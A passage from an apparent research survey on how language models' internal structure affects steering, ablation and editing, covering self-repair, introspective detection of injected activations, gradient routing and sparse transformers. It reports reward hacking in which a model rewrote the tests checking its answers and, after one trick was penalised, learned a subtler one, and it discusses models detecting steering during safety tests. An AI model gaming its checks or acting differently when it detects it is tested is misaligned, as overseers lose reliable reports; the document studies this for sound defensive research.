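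Comparing checkpoints of one model comes closer to isolating the effect of structure, because the architecture and size stay fixed while the representations change. In She and colleagues' study, an intervention that had no effect at first began to work as the model's concepts became more separable. This is evidence that at least one kind of structure makes a model easier to steer, though training length and ability also increase between checkpoints.

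Moskvoretskii and colleagues found the clearest case of a model becoming more resistant to steering. They added the same vectors from pre-training, at the same relative strength, to OLMo-3 after each stage of post-training. The vectors still worked after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but they had less effect on evil and sycophancy. The resistance seems to have come from this deliberate training against harmful behaviour rather than from the internal organisation formed in pre-training.

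Neither checkpoint study was designed to measure damage to unrelated abilities, so neither can show whether fragility grows or shrinks as structure forms. The evidence on fragility comes from fully trained models. In Raj's experiments, fragility limited steering more than resistance did, but the theory of steering strength predicts some of the damage from steering in any well-trained model, however it organises its concepts.

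## Experiments on recovery and compensation after an intervention

Ali and colleagues suggested that steering has less effect in larger models because more computation follows it. If later layers undo part of an intervention, even the best steering vector will lose some of its effect. Researchers have tested for this by removing or altering one part of a network and measuring how the rest responds. The rest often offsets some of the change, but much of the offset seems to come from fixed properties of the network, and only some of it looks like a reaction to the intervention.

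### Self-repair after ablation

The oldest evidence comes from *ablation*, which means switching off a component or overwriting its output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family one at a time, on 1,209 prompts that test factual recall. They replaced each layer's output with its output for a different prompt, then measured the top-ranked token's *logit*, which is the score the model converts into a probability.

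The experiment compared two measures of a component's importance. The *direct effect* is what the component adds to the logit through the residual stream, with every other component held fixed. The *total effect* is how much the logit changes when the component is ablated and later components can change in response. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it ought to be at least as large, since ablation also removes an input to later components.

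Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a numerical example. An attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but when they ablate the head, the logit falls by only 0.2. The rest of the network has made up the difference:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

McGrath and colleagues found two sources of self-repair. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They called this the Hydra effect. The second source was the late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token but lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted it was ablated. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

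This model had such backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that encourages spare capacity by switching off random parts of a network during training. Dropout had been an earlier explanation for such backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training occasionally breaks components and has a similar effect, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda repeated the measurement on ordinary text, ablating single heads in several families of models. Self-repair was common in later layers, but partial and very noisy. For the same head, it ranged from close to zero on some tokens to more than the head's direct effect on others, where removing the head improved the prediction.

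Some of the repair comes from normalisation rather than from other components compensating. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the division shrinks what remains by less. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the ablated head supplied 0.5 of it, and the change in normalisation scales everything up by 2 per cent. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though the other components' outputs haven't changed. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers.

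Another part of the repair is called *anti-erasure*. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one reads this and subtracts 0.7x, for a net gain of 0.3x. If a researcher ablates the early component, the later one subtracts nothing, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons accounted for much of this effect, and they differed from prompt to prompt.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single clean explanation. They suggested that it might partly be a by-product of how transformers build up an answer, with each layer reducing the error that remains in the residual stream. A later head would then make a correction whenever an earlier head had not made it. They supported this idea by finding heads that do less when a researcher feeds the heads' own output back into their input. However, induction heads don't seem to be repaired at all, which counts against the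 idea.

### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. On their account, some components counteract others all the time, and ablation only reveals this. This extends anti-erasure from a few late-layer neurons to self-repair in general.

Their experiment varies the strength of a signal instead of deleting it. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted, so one was true and the other false. If a neuron's activation is a on the statement and a′ on its partner, m is the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to any value v then amounts to a *dose*

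λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at λ = −1 it gives the signal for the opposite answer.

Ablating a neuron can damage the model's answer on one statement and reinforce it on another. In an invented example, a neuron has activation 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m is 2. Ablation sets the activation to 0. On the true statement, Δ is −2 and the dose is −2, which is a signal for "false" twice as strong as the false statement itself produces. On the false statement, Δ is 2 and the dose is +2, which strengthens the correct signal.

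In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the core's dose and measured what other components contributed to the right answer. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the core, and γ is the fixed strength with which it responds to the core. A component with a negative γ is a *counterweight*. Suppose own is −0.2 and γ is −0.8. In the intact model, the component contributes −1.0, working against the right answer. When the core's signal is removed, it contributes −0.2. A researcher may see this gain of 0.8 and conclude that the component compensated for the loss, even though γ did not change.

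Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were *relays*, which pass on the core's signal. Lines fitted to the results at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. The models' base versions showed the same pattern, so it arises in pre-training. The size of γ correlated with how well a component's input weights lined up with the core's output weights, so a developer could roughly predict the size of γ without running the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

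The main weakness is the narrow sample. The study covers one task and one answer token, and Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The ratio of 52 to 16 is therefore weak evidence about networks in general.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, defend the older view that some components are dormant backups. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three heads normally supply "Mary". The model's preference for the right name, measured as a logit gap, was 2.57, and ablating all three heads changed it by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

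To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured each head's importance before and after removing the three main heads, then ranked the heads by how much their importance grew. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, while the best measure from the intact model alone scored 0.67. The ranking's score fell to 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general.

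These results don't refute the counterweight account, because a counterweight can look dormant. If own is 0.8 and γ is −0.8, the component contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.8 once the core's signal is gone. The two accounts differ when the signal is only partly reduced. A backup would stay at its resting level until the signal fell below some threshold, while a counterweight would change in proportion throughout. Gong and colleagues can't distinguish the two because they only removed heads completely. Ahmad and colleagues tested intermediate doses, including on the same GPT-2 circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could reach responded linearly and all seven were counterweights. This favours the counterweight account for most of the components tested so far, though three heads remain unexplained and a different smooth curve might fit as well as a line.

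A counterweight would be easier for a developer to plan for than a backup with a threshold. A counterweight offsets a fixed share of any moderate change, so the developer can measure that share and strengthen the change to compensate. If the counterweight offsets 70 per cent, a change about 3.3 times as strong will have the intended effect. Small trial changes wouldn't reveal a backup with a threshold.

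### Basins that absorb small pushes

Steering adds something to the activations instead of removing it, and later layers may offset the addition too. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) rotated an activation vector step by step without changing its length, passed each version through several layers, and measured how quickly the output changed. They call a region where the output changes slowly a basin. Within a basin, the layers draw neighbouring activations together. The basins are separated by ridges, where a small rotation changes the output a lot.

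Activations from real text mostly lay in separate basins. Artificial vectors with similar statistics tended to share a basin, so the pattern depends on more than the average size and spread of the activations. As the artificial vectors passed through more layers, they behaved more like natural ones. This is passive error correction, like a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl.

On this account, later layers absorb a weak push, but a push strong enough to cross a ridge into another basin has a lasting effect. This would help explain the S-shaped response to steering strength that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived and observed. Finlayson and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B Instruct has one basin for complying with requests and another for refusing them. When they moved the activation into the refusal basin at a single token, the model refused to explain why the sky is blue.

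Finlayson and colleagues also used the basins to choose a separate steering strength for each token, so that the push would land at the bottom of the next basin. They steered Llama 3.1 8B to continue English text in Chinese. On web text unlike the text used for tuning, the best fixed strength still gave a non-Chinese token 8.2 per cent of the time. The basin method reduced this to 6.6 per cent, and choosing the best strength for every token with hindsight gave 3.9 per cent. The gain is modest, but it shows that developers can use a structure that resists weak steering to decide how hard to push. The team measured this gain only for switching between languages, where success is unusually easy to define.

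### Restarting under steering

A model that writes more than one token can also recover through its own output, because everything it writes becomes part of its input. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied responses in which a steered model breaks off, says it has made a mistake and starts again. They asked five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families for 38 explanations, such as how to calculate a probability. While each model answered, they pushed its activations at every token along an unrelated sparse autoencoder latent, such as one for body positions. A judge model split each response into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, and scored each attempt out of 100. The researchers set the steering strength for each latent so that first attempts would score about 30.

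Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of responses. The other four models did so in under 1 per cent. In one case, Llama began an answer on probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions, and this attempt scored 0. It then said it had made a mistake and gave an explanation that scored 75, despite an irrelevant reference to Snell's law of optics. The steering was active throughout. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

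McKenzie and colleagues could raise or lower the rate in Llama-3.3-70B:

| Condition | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, with a prompt to watch for going off-topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Steering, with 26 selected latents switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |

They had selected the 26 latents because their activity differed between responses paired with their own prompts and responses paired with other prompts. Switching off random latents with similar activity left the rate at 4.2 per cent, and switching off the selected ones also had an effect on 20 new prompts. This is good evidence that the latents contribute to restarting, but not that they are a dedicated monitor, since about half were more active when the text was on topic. McKenzie and colleagues therefore no longer call them "off-topic detectors" in the July 2026 version of the paper.

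They also tested whether the restart depends on the altered activations or only on the text. They gave the unsteered model off-topic openings written by steered models, as the start of its own answer. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those restarts improved the answer. On matching prompts, the steered model restarted in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a correction, and steering makes correction rarer and less successful.

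The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues compared how well the model stayed on topic under continued steering from three starting points. Its continuation scored 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic opening that was as long as the correction but written without steering, and 54.5 after its own correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from internal mechanisms that the correction triggers, or corrective wording might simply be more useful context than an ordinary opening.

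The gap between Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller models is weak evidence that larger models resist steering more. McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of scale from the effects of architecture and training. They also steered the 70B model 41 per cent of the way through its layers, and the others at 48 to 62 per cent. They chose the earlier layer because it gave clearer results, but it also left more of the network to respond to the steering. Training a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but no more successfully.

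The headline rate also depends on the measure, which leaves out responses that drift back to the subject with no explicit acknowledgement and so may make recovery look rarer than it is. However, when McKenzie and colleagues used the same strength for every latent instead of tuning it for each one, successful restarts peaked at 1.0 per cent across the ten strengths they tried.

### Detecting altered activations

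A model could respond to steering more selectively if it could tell that someone had changed its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this ability in Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought", sometimes added a steering vector for a concept such as dust or poetry, and asked whether they detected anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Opus 4.1 gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, and the vectors did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

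Detecting a disturbance and identifying it seem to be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 per cent. But neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

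Lederman and Mahowald's stricter controls also show that some apparent detection is only a tendency to say yes. Under one setting, injections made Qwen claim 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it reported injections into another model as often as into itself. At some layers, though, Qwen's reports about its own activations were still clearly more common than any of these false claims.

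*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced Gemma 3 27B's ability to detect injected vectors to features that respond to many kinds of vector and suppress later features that would otherwise produce a "no". The base model reported injections about as often when there were none, so it could not detect them. In OLMo-3.1-32B, detection appeared after direct preference optimisation, although nobody had trained the model for it. Gemma can also detect many more injections than it does by default. Removing its refusal direction raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, similarly raised detection in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent by adding to the prompt a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

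However, models that can detect an intervention do not necessarily resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors. The best model detected 95.5 per cent of injected concepts that were absent from its training, with no false alarms. The researchers then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the wrong answer more often than before the fine-tuning. In Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, the rate rose from 21.2 to 34.8 per cent.

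Something other than detection may have made the models easier to steer. At high strengths, the original models often wrote gibberish, which counted as failed steering, while the fine-tuned ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The fine-tuning had also weakened Qwen's safety training, so it complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1 per cent. The experiment still shows that a model can report an intervention accurately without being able to counter it. Detection matters more for safety tests that use steering, because a model that detects the steering could behave differently.

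### How much correction these effects prevent

Self-repair is the largest of the measured effects, but it mainly hinders interventions on single components. A developer who switches off one layer to remove a behaviour may find most of the behaviour still there. If the cause is a counterweight, a stronger intervention would overcome it, but the model may then prove fragile. The prediction error added by weak steering grows with the square of its strength, so a push 3.3 times as strong would add about 11 times the error, unless the network also offsets the side effects.

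Restarting is a much smaller obstacle, and it may hardly apply to the corrections that developers want to make. McKenzie and colleagues steered models towards concrete, irrelevant subjects. They left out abstract latents, such as one for declining a request diplomatically, because models struggle to recognise such steering as abnormal. A chatbot steered to be less flattering still answers the question, so it produces no off-topic text to prompt a restart. Nobody has yet measured how often models restart when steered towards honesty or away from harmful content.

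The same mechanisms could protect a model against someone who steers it towards harmful behaviour. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish beneficial steering from hostile steering, so anything that makes it more resistant to one will probably make it more resistant to the other. Their self-monitoring prompt would be an easy defence to add, but even with it, the model did not successfully restart in more than 85 per cent of steered responses. An attacker who can alter activations can usually also remove the prompt, steer more strongly or switch off the latents involved in the resistance.

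## Experiments that target or redesign the structure itself

Self-repair makes it hard to change a trained network one part at a time, but it doesn't show which feature of the network's organisation causes this difficulty. Experiments that act on the structure test this more directly. Some researchers measure a trained model's organisation and then intervene on the parts their measure identifies. Others change the training to give the model a different organisation, then check whether it is easier to edit.

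### The synergistic core

Riedl and Rosas want to use the distinction between redundant and synergistic information as a test of emergence. Researchers can also use it to choose which parts of a model to intervene on. In human vision, for example, each eye can see the colour of a cup (redundant), but stereoscopic depth needs both eyes (synergistic).

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied the distinction to attention heads. They gave models prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. At each of 100 generated tokens, they recorded the length of every head's output vector as a measure of how active the head was. For each pair of heads, they then estimated how much information persisted from one token to the next in both heads separately,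 and how much persisted only in the two together. They averaged these estimates over all the pairs that included a given head, ranked the heads on each average, and subtracted:

score = synergy rank − redundancy rank

Suppose a model has 100 heads and rank 100 is the highest. A head that ranks 90th for synergy and 30th for redundancy scores 60, so its interactions are mainly synergistic.

The concentration of synergy in the middle layers, which Riedl and Rosas cite, comes from this study. It appeared in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and among the experts of DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model. Randomly initialised networks lacked it, and in Pythia-1B it formed gradually during training. The *synergistic core*, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region, is therefore emergent structure rather than a by-product of the transformer's design. The measure is coarse,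 though. It ignores the content of a head's output, and Riedl and Rosas point out that it detects synergy only between pairs. (Rosas is an author of both papers, so their favourable account of the core is not independent support.)

To test whether the core matters, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the 25 per cent most synergistic heads and gave the models problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Accuracy fell much further than when they added noise to the same share of randomly chosen heads. Adding noise to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least. Switching heads off in order of synergy also changed the models' next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order.

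This matches the prediction that behaviour that depends on synergistic information should be fragile. However, the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads can be in any layer, so the damage might come from the heads' position rather than their synergy. Comparing more and less synergistic heads within the same layers would separate the two explanations. Evidence also conflicts on how much the middle layers matter. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies that removed middle layers with little loss, and suggest that those studies used tasks that need little integration of information.

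The core also affected how well training worked. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, updating only half of the attention heads. They did five runs each with the most synergistic half, the most redundant half and a random half. The synergistic half gave the highest accuracy. Its advantage, measured as Hedges' g (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs), was about 5.0 over the redundant half and 1.4 over the random half. A value of 5 means that the runs hardly overlapped, but it doesn't measure how many more problems the model solved. A smaller advantage over the random half is expected, because a random half contains about half of the synergistic heads.

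Supervised fine-tuning showed no significant difference between the three groups. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that supervised training encourages memorisation, which can happen anywhere in the network, while reinforcement learning encourages more general skills. But they used a different dataset for supervised training, so the difference in results may not come from the training method. They also scored each reinforcement-learning run by the best of its last six checkpoints, which probably raised the scores in all three groups.

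If these results hold for other models and tasks, the heads that respond best to reinforcement learning are also the ones where disturbance does the most harm. Training the core could then have more effect, but with a greater risk of damaging something else. The experiment measured only mathematics, so it can't show how large that risk is. It also taught the model a skill, and removing an unwanted behaviour might work differently.

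### Communities of modules

A different map of a model's structure gave no such advantage. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) tested whether training only the parts associated with a skill teaches that skill better. They used three models with about 7 billion weights each: Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, a chat model derived from Llama. They divided each model into modules, each a single weight matrix in one layer.

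They connected modules to skills through 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 listed which of 53 cognitive skills, such as planning or working memory, each sampled question required. Bhandari and colleagues then pruned the model separately for each dataset, deleting the weights that mattered least for its questions. A module was important to a dataset if most of its weights survived and the pruned model's accuracy had changed little. The link between a skill and a module combines the two steps:

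link = sum over all datasets of (questions that need the skill × importance of the module)

For example, suppose 80 logistics questions and 20 history questions need planning, and a module's importance is 0.9 for logistics and 0.5 for history. If these were the only datasets, the module's link to planning would be 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5 = 82.

In the resulting network, modules that served similar skills formed communities, each with its own mix of skills. However, the groups of skills that tended to share modules did not match the usual categories of cognitive science, such as memory or language.

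Next, Bhandari and colleagues chose datasets whose skills matched a community and fine-tuned the models on them. They updated either the matching community, an equal number of randomly chosen modules, or every module. Updating the community moved its weights furthest from their original values, but gave no clear gain in accuracy over updating random modules. Updating every module gave the highest accuracy in all three models.

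The random modules were a weak comparison. They were the same types of matrix as the community's and came from only one or two layers away, and neighbouring layers may do similar work. A skill could therefore depend on a broad region of the network without depending on the exact modules within it. Updating every module also adjusts more weights, which may be enough to explain its advantage.

The result still counts against a simple form of local control, in which a developer finds the part responsible for a skill and changes only that part. Several parts of these models could learn from the same data, so changing one community gives little assurance about what the rest of the network can do. Global fine-tuning avoids having to find the right part, but it changes weights that other behaviours depend on. Local fine-tuning might still be worthwhile if it affects those behaviours less, which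 Bhandari and colleagues did not measure.

Removing a feature can harm other tasks even when its location is known exactly. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves this for a simplified attention model in which training assigns each of three features to a head at random. One feature serves task A, another serves task B, and the third helps task B but interferes with task A. With probability 4/9, the third feature ends up alone in its head. Deleting that head then reduces the error on task A by about t² but increases the error on task B by about 3t², where t is a constant in the model. Separating features into different heads removes one cause of side effects, but it can't help when one task needs a feature that interferes with the other task.

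### Gradient routing

Training normally adjusts all the weights in response to every text, which leaves a developer with no control over where the network stores what it learns. *Gradient routing* changes this. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in the weight would alter the model's error. In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies the resulting update by a mask that depends on the text:

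change in weight = −(learning rate × mask × gradient)

A text updates a weight as usual if the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the mask is 0. A developer can therefore let texts about virology update only a reserved block of neurons, then delete that block after training.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. In one experiment, a model with 303 million weights learned to predict the word "California" only through a single dimension of the residual stream in 13 of its layers. They could then make the model write about California by adding one number to that dimension, whereas a steering vector normally needs a value for every dimension.

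The same dimension also came to represent Oregon, Sacramento and Los Angeles, although Cloud and colleagues had routed only "California". They call this effect *absorption*. They suggest that once the reserved part contains useful features, the model uses them on related texts too, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from. If they are right, organisation that nobody specified in detail can make control easier, because the developer doesn't have to label every relevant text.

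Removing the reserved part was less clean because it also badly damaged performance on ordinary text, though further training repaired most of that damage. In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on texts relevant to biological weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The increase became larger on the biology texts, as intended, only after 32 steps of repair training. The model was then trained again on two biology examples, and its error remained 0.18 above the original on the biology texts and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

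In experiments with children's stories, Cloud and colleagues also found that performance on the stories they wanted to keep fell in proportion to the amount of routed data. The method was sensitive to the choice of texts, neurons and mask values.

*Selective gradient masking*, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed with Anthropic, reduces this cost. It treats three groups of training texts differently:

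- Texts labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject update only the reserved weights.
- A sample of texts labelled as harmless passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- The remaining texts, whose labels may be uncertain, train all the weights as usual.

The largest test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. In each layer, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Setting these to zero after training made the model worse at biology than a model that had never seen the biology articles, because that model had still learned some biology from articles on medicine and chemistry. The routed model lost some of its other knowledge of medicine and chemistry, but less than a model trained without articles on those subjects.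 On general subjects, it performed as if about 5 per cent of its training compute had been wasted.

Shilov and colleagues then retrained the models on biology and measured how quickly they caught up with an ordinary model. They also included RMU, a method meant to erase knowledge from a finished model by corrupting its internal representations of the subject.

| Method | Training steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens needed |
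|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Training without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The large difference from RMU suggests that the knowledge had mostly gone rather than become inaccessible. The small lead over the model trained without biology articles means less. When Shilov and colleagues compared the routed model with a filtered one that was equally good on general subjects, the two relearned biology at a similar rate in the later stages.

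They also measured how much unlabelled material leaked into the rest of the network. They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model retained as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would gain from about 965,000, less than 1 per cent as many. Leakage was lower in larger models, which is encouraging, but they tested only models with 8 to 64 million weights. Spanish is also easier to separate from English than most unwanted behaviours are from wanted ones.

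### Removable modules at larger scale

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects and to models with up to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM, gives every layer a small extra MLP for each sensitive subject. Training on a virology text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the network. The developer can then serve the same model with different modules switched on, for example enabling the virology module only for approved laboratories.

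In a small model trained on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on the main collection, meaning that it predicted those texts as well as an ordinary model did after 94 per cent of its training. It scored an average of 0.95 on topics whose module was switched on. Models trained separately on filtered data scored 0.96 on both. With the relevant module switched off, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, slightly below the 0.65 of a model that had never seen those stories. Both scores are this high because a model can learn much of what it needs to predict a story about deadlines from other stories, and no module can isolate that part.

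Roland and colleagues also tested models with 800 million weights on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module removed its subject about as well as filtering it out of the training data, and the subject was harder to restore by fine-tuning than after conventional unlearning. As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removal reduced their ability on the removed subject by increasing amounts but had little effect on the others. The restoration tests used only about half a million tokens per subject, so they provide little evidence about whether a determined attacker with more data could restore it.

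### Routing an unwanted behaviour

Removing a subject is easier to define than correcting a behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case of *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. A developer can penalise the hacks a monitor detects, but the model may then learn others the monitor misses.

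The GRAFT method adds two sets of neurons to an already trained model. Answers that a monitor flags update only the "forget" set, while other answers update both sets. The model also practises a related task with the forget set switched off, which helps it work without that set. After training, the developer deletes the forget set.

Ward and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles that the model answered in code. The model could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. The monitor detected only the crudest trick, substituting a test that always passes. Penalising this trick eliminated it, but the model instead learned to remove one of the puzzle's rules from the test, which it did in about 26 per cent of answers. The GRAFT model cheated in up to 38 per cent of answers before the deletion step and almost never afterwards. On a version of the puzzles with no opportunity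 to cheat, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

One comparison comes close to isolating the effect of structure. Ward and colleagues trained a model with the same two sets of neurons as the GRAFT model, but let every answer update both sets and deleted one after training. This model solved about as many puzzles but cheated in roughly 22 per cent of answers. Both models had the same architecture and lost the same number of neurons, so the difference in cheating came from whether training had kept the cheating separate.

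The experiment is weaker evidence that the forget set absorbs hacks the monitor can't detect. Such hacks hardly appeared during GRAFT training, probably because the model already earned full reward with the crude trick. In toy environments with a much smaller model, undetectable hacks did appear, and deletion still reduced them. Ward and colleagues still consider their evidence for absorption weak, and warn that GRAFT can fail if what the forget set learns from detected hacks doesn't carry over to undetected ones.

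They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of programming work. Half of the records contained hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks were labelled. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT version never did so on 99 test tasks, while the version without routing cheated on about 80 per cent of them and a version trained only on honest examples on about 30 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run. Without the prompt, the advantage mostly disappeared, because the version without routing also rarely cheated, and it solved more tasks than the GRAFT version.

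A model that refuses to cheat even on request has become harder to control by prompt. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that this may be undesirable, since the model is disobeying its user. The loss in performance also varied. Models trained with GRAFT often learned the intended task less well than models trained with penalties, possibly because useful skills ended up in the forget set and were lost with it.

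### Weight-sparse transformers

Routing separates only the subjects or behaviours that a developer has chosen in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole network less entangled. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

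They compared sparse and ordinary models on 20 simple choices, such as whether code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that could choose correctly when they froze every other component at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. The circuit for quotation marks needed only nine connections. In that circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

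The evidence that small circuits help with control is more limited. Gao and colleagues found that one model tracks nested brackets by averaging a signal over the preceding text. They correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Understanding a circuit can therefore show when a model will fail, which helps developers fix the fault and attackers exploit it.

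Gao and colleagues also used a sparse model to steer an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar attempt to make it write a colon instead of a new line had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary, and two successes on punctuation don't show that the method would work for honesty or flattery.

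Small circuits can still share components with other circuits. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine. The channels that count brackets have 283 connections. Editing such a part could affect whatever else depends on it. Individual weights may be a more precise target. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can each be given a meaningful explanation, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. Even with an explanation for a weight, developers would still need to test what happens when they change it.

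Sparse models require much more compute than routing. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of the same ability, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. Keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights also remained difficult.

### Structure or overlap

These experiments suggest that internal structure limits control more when it is overlapping and distributed. Routed models have more specialised parts than ordinary models, yet developers can remove a subject or behaviour from them more cleanly, so specialisation itself does not seem to make networks hard to change. The GRAFT comparison is the best evidence, because deleting the same number of neurons worked only when training had kept the unwanted behaviour separate.

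Routing's advantage probably comes partly from developers knowing where to look, because they chose the location. But ordinary models also seem less separable. Gao and colleagues used the same search on sparse and ordinary models and still found far larger circuits in the ordinary ones. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually takes many neurons, even though those neurons are readable.

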